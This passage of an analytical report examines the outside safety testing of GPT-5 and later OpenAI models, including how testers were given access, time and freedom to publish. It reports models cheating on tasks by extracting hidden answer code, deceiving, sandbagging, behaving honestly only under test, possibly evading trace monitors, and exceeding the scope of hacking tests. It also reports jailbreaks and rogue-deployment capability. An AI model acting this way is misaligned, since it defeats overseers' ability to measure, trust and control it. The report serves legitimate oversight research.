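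Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for Apollo's results than for METR's. A model that recognises a test of honesty can pass by behaving honestly only during the test. In a test of software skill, it has no obvious reason to do badly, and optimising for the grader's approval would raise its score. METR (2026) later raised the same concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

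### How far to trust reasoning traces

METR used the model's reasoning traces to look for sandbagging. Apollo, which had rate-limited access to the traces, used them to identify deceptive intent and evaluation awareness. This evidence is reliable only if the traces reflect the reasoning behind the model's actions and the model cannot easily keep parts of that reasoning out of them.

OpenAI's April 2026 additions to the card support the two groups on both points. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and GPT-5's traces were on average more informative than o3's. Like o3, GPT-5 was also poor at following a user's instructions about what to write in its trace, and a model with little control over its trace should have trouble hiding a plan there.

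These findings have limits. Shorter traces were less informative. Following a user's instructions about a trace also differs from concealing something for one's own ends, although a model that can't do the first would probably struggle with the second. In its own research, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from the trace. An elaborate scheme should therefore be easier to catch than a simple one, such as giving up early on a hard task, which takes hardly any planning. METR also found passages of non-standard language in GPT-5's traces, which makes them harder to interpret. OpenAI's measurements are of GPT-5 and o3, so they may not hold for newer models.

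### Testing METR's forecast

METR was first able to check the claim about margin with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a smaller gain than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR again found that the model posed low risk from AI research or rogue replication. The claim held, but the check was incomplete because METR left out sabotage within AI companies. It said that a convincing answer on sabotage might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

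METR also found a weakness in the wording of its original claim. It had defined the margin by the size of the improvement, so a surprisingly large jump would fall outside the claim rather than refute it. In the new report, METR forecast the next six months instead. It combined the fastest plausible growth with a high estimate of the current horizon, allowed for OpenAI having better models in-house, and calculated a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

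By the summer METR could no longer say whether OpenAI's models had stayed within that limit. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

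METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this meant OpenAI could catch the misbehavior. It added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. The drop from 8% to 4% that Apollo reported could also reflect evasion, though GPT-5's limited control over its traces makes this less likely.

Models have since come closer to being capable of rogue replication. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have sustained it if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down, so this was still well short of rogue replication.

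The closest thing to a direct measurement for AI research comes from another company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounting for most of the acceleration. That is far below the threat model's factor of ten, but the threat model concerns how fast researchers work, while the estimate concerns how fast the models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was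 low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models remain weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

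## Access, time and independence

OpenAI decided which versions of GPT-5 the outside groups could use, for how long, and what they could publish. The fullest account of these terms comes from OpenAI itself, which answered a questionnaire about GPT-5 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a December report that grades eight AI developers on their safety practices. The institute could not check individual claims and assumed that the companies' official reports were true. The system card and METR's reports support some of OpenAI's answers, but others rest only on the company's word.

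Elon Musk's company xAI and Google DeepMind answered the same questions:

| | OpenAI (GPT-5) | xAI (Grok 4) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access for any tester | Helpful-only model | Helpful-only or base model | Ordinary model with safety filters off |
| Longest continuous access before release | 2 to 3 weeks | Over 5 weeks | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Limits on queries | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |
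| Outside tests finished | After broad internal use began | Before broad internal use | Not stated |
| Publication of pre-release findings | With OpenAI's approval | After company review | Company's own summary |

### What the testers could use

The questionnaire listed five levels of access. OpenAI ticked the lowest three, the third being access to the helpful-only model. It did not tick the fourth, fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples), or the fifth, access to the model's weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs).

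Both omissions limited what the tests could find, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and activations might show signs of deception that never appear in the model's text. METR thought its methods were enough for GPT-5, but expected to need more rigorous ones, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning, as models approach dangerous levels of capability. The lack of internal access was more serious for Apollo, which was trying to tell honest behaviour from behaviour put on for a test using only the model's actions and limited access to its reasoning traces.

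OpenAI gave no figures for its query caps, so it is hard to say how much they limited testers, but they could have mattered. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. That test varied the budget, not the rate of queries, but a tester with a daily limit and three weeks to work faces a similar choice between fewer attempts and shorter ones.

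OpenAI gave UK AISI the deepest access, which was to the safeguards and included how the monitor worked and the reasoning it produced. CAISI tested under a newly signed agreement with OpenAI that covered work before and after release.

Testers also had to consider that if OpenAI kept their prompts, it could end up training later models on the test. xAI and Google DeepMind said that they neither logged nor kept testers' exchanges with the model. OpenAI said that it offered the same arrangement on request, if technically feasible. Three months later, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could read the model's reasoning only through a channel where OpenAI might keep the test material.

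### How long they had

METR had access for three weeks, which is consistent with OpenAI's answer about the longest continuous access. FAR.AI had one week. The helpful-only version that SecureBio tested is dated 26 July, twelve days before release, so SecureBio probably had less than two weeks for its agent tasks, its long design problem and part of its manual questioning. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on it before release.

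Short schedules leave little time to deal with problems. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

xAI and Google DeepMind both reported longer periods, but these are weak evidence of better testing. xAI did not name its testers. Google DeepMind's partners delivered only interim findings before launch and continued afterwards. The index's reviewers gave xAI a D for risk assessment and advised it to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4, despite its claim to the longest period of the three.

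When the tests took place relative to deployment matters more than how many weeks they lasted. OpenAI said that the external tests finished after broad internal deployment, which the questionnaire defines as many teams in the company having the model for normal use. METR objected to this in the card itself. If METR had found a serious risk of sabotage, rogue replication or runaway AI research, the best time for countermeasures would already have passed. Delaying the public release would not stop a model from sabotaging the company's research once employees rely on it, or a thief from stealing its weights once they exist.

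METR proposed assessing these risks before or during training, with a margin to cover later models, as it had tried to do for GPT-5. The objection applies less to the biological tests, because OpenAI's main concern there was misuse by the public, who had no access to the model until release.

OpenAI did not break its own rules, which call for safeguards during development only at the Critical level. It told the institute that it had no model at that level. But outsiders could not finish checking that judgement until much of the company was already using GPT-5.

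### Who paid and who chose the methods

The index's reviewers judged a tester's independence by its ties to the developer, its freedom to choose methods, its access and its freedom to publish. A tester can meet some of these criteria but not others. For example, it might take no money from a developer but still need the developer's permission to publish.

OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 post that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using the model. Some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a group that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI does not say which of GPT-5's testers it paid.

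METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group takes no compensation for its evaluations, though OpenAI and other companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. METR is funded by donations, so it depends on OpenAI for access but not for income, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. Microsoft is much less independent because it has a large stake in OpenAI's success. OpenAI did not name it when the questionnaire asked about testers with no financial or governance ties.

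The testers had more freedom over their methods than over other parts of the testing, except for Gray Swan's participants, who followed OpenAI's scoring guides. Every group could use only the methods its access allowed.

No outsider appears to have reviewed OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5, for instance by examining its raw results or how it interpreted them. The index has a separate entry for such reviews and lists none for any of the eight companies' models. OpenAI had arranged something similar for gpt-oss, two models it released for anyone to download earlier in August 2025. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results for worst-case misuse. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. It could have used the same approach for its own biology tests of GPT-5.

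### Who controlled publication

OpenAI told the institute that groups that independently test the released model can publish their findings without asking permission. Findings from testing before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and groups need OpenAI's approval to publish them.

Under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's post, any work that a tester produces with a "non-public model" is confidential, meaning any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. The release of GPT-5 therefore did not lift this restriction on results from early versions or from the helpful-only model. Those results include SecureBio's scores on the agent tasks and Apollo's 28% deception rate, which are among the most informative about what could happen if safety training failed. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.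 OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

METR published its own report on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it, and said the review had not changed the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone. Sato listed what METR had removed: details and exact wording from its checklist of questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about the interim report. None of this sounds like a conclusion that OpenAI would have found unwelcome. In the Codex-Max report, METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, but legally OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

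OpenAI describes its review more broadly, as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy leaves more room for disagreement, because a dispute over what the facts show can easily become one over the conclusion.

OpenAI also had the final say over the system card. It sent its summaries to the testers first so that they could correct errors, and it included some unwelcome findings, such as METR's objection about timing and UK AISI's jailbreak that evaded every safeguard. But readers cannot know what it left out, including whatever CAISI found.

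### How observers judged the arrangements

The index's eight reviewers gave OpenAI a B for risk assessment, the highest letter grade any company received, which Anthropic also got. They credited OpenAI with covering more risks, in more detail, than its competitors. They were much harsher on independence, finding that external reviewers across the industry were not truly independent, and they asked OpenAI for more and stronger channels for independent audit. The two judgements are compatible because the grading scale describes a B as "limited external review".

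The reviewers identified the Chinese company Z.ai as the only one that let testers publish without censorship. Its example shows that freedom to publish can achieve little on its own. The tester Z.ai named belongs to a Chinese government ministry and examined "general safety issues", and the company received a D+ for risk assessment.

OpenAI argues that confidentiality lets it share more and that payment sustains the field of qualified testers. Testers who sign an agreement can see reasoning traces, helpful-only models and unpublished facts about training. METR's experience supports the argument for confidentiality, since OpenAI's private answers made METR much more confident in its conclusions. METR also considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets. But OpenAI's terms let it veto conclusions about risk, and protecting trade secrets requires a veto only over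 technical details.

METR called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, but it was judging its own work. Praise from uninvolved observers is harder to find. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI's detailed system card and extensive external red teaming. That praise was for ChatGPT Agent, which was released three weeks before GPT-5. It applies only partly to GPT-5, which reused ChatGPT Agent's monitoring models.

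The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, wanted more time from OpenAI's recruited red-teamers. He quoted a total of more than 9,000 hours, or 22.5 hours each. The card now gives a lower total, roughly twelve hours each, which strengthens his complaint. An average is a poor measure of depth, however, since a few specialists may have worked for weeks while many others spent an hour or two.

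The index has a slant. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an article about the July 2026 edition, notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the verdict on independence, because OpenAI's own answers and contracts establish the main facts.

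### The European standard

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a more concrete standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI decide whether a release warrants outside testing.

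The code also requires adequate access, information, time and resources. Its examples of access include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which OpenAI gave to some groups, and the model's chains of thought, which it gave to METR and Apollo with restrictions. The code also lists activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would alter its output, but OpenAI did not report giving access to either. Because these are only examples, their absence does not prove that access was inadequate.

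The code and OpenAI's policy differ more clearly on testers' data. The code forbids developers to store or analyse a test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Under OpenAI's policy, evaluators had to ask for their data not to be kept, and OpenAI could reply that this was not feasible. The index's reviewers concluded that companies in general fell short of the code's standard for independent oversight.

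### What had changed by late 2026

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and reports of misbehaviour inside the company. METR still worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks for reports that state exactly what a test is meant to show, how many attempts the model had and how the testers looked for cheating. The GPT-5 card would not have met this standard, since it omits the number of attempts in Pattern Labs' tests. OpenAI now also asks groups that measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This could keep testers from underestimating a model, but it can't replace their own setups, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly worse in Codex than in METR's usual setup.

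Time remained a problem in the testing of GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in only six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

Outside testing also became a source of risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests run by UK AISI and Irregular. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Tighter rules could prevent accidents but also make it harder to measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

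The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lowered OpenAI's grade for risk assessment to C+ but ranked the company first in that category, partly for its varied work with external testers. The number of indicators and reviewers had changed since December, so the lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's testing got worse.

METR has moved its work closer to the stage at which it thinks these risks arise. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. METR now proposes that developers let it examine their internal incidents, test whether their own agents could do serious harm undetected, and measure how much AI is speeding up their research. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard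 for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.
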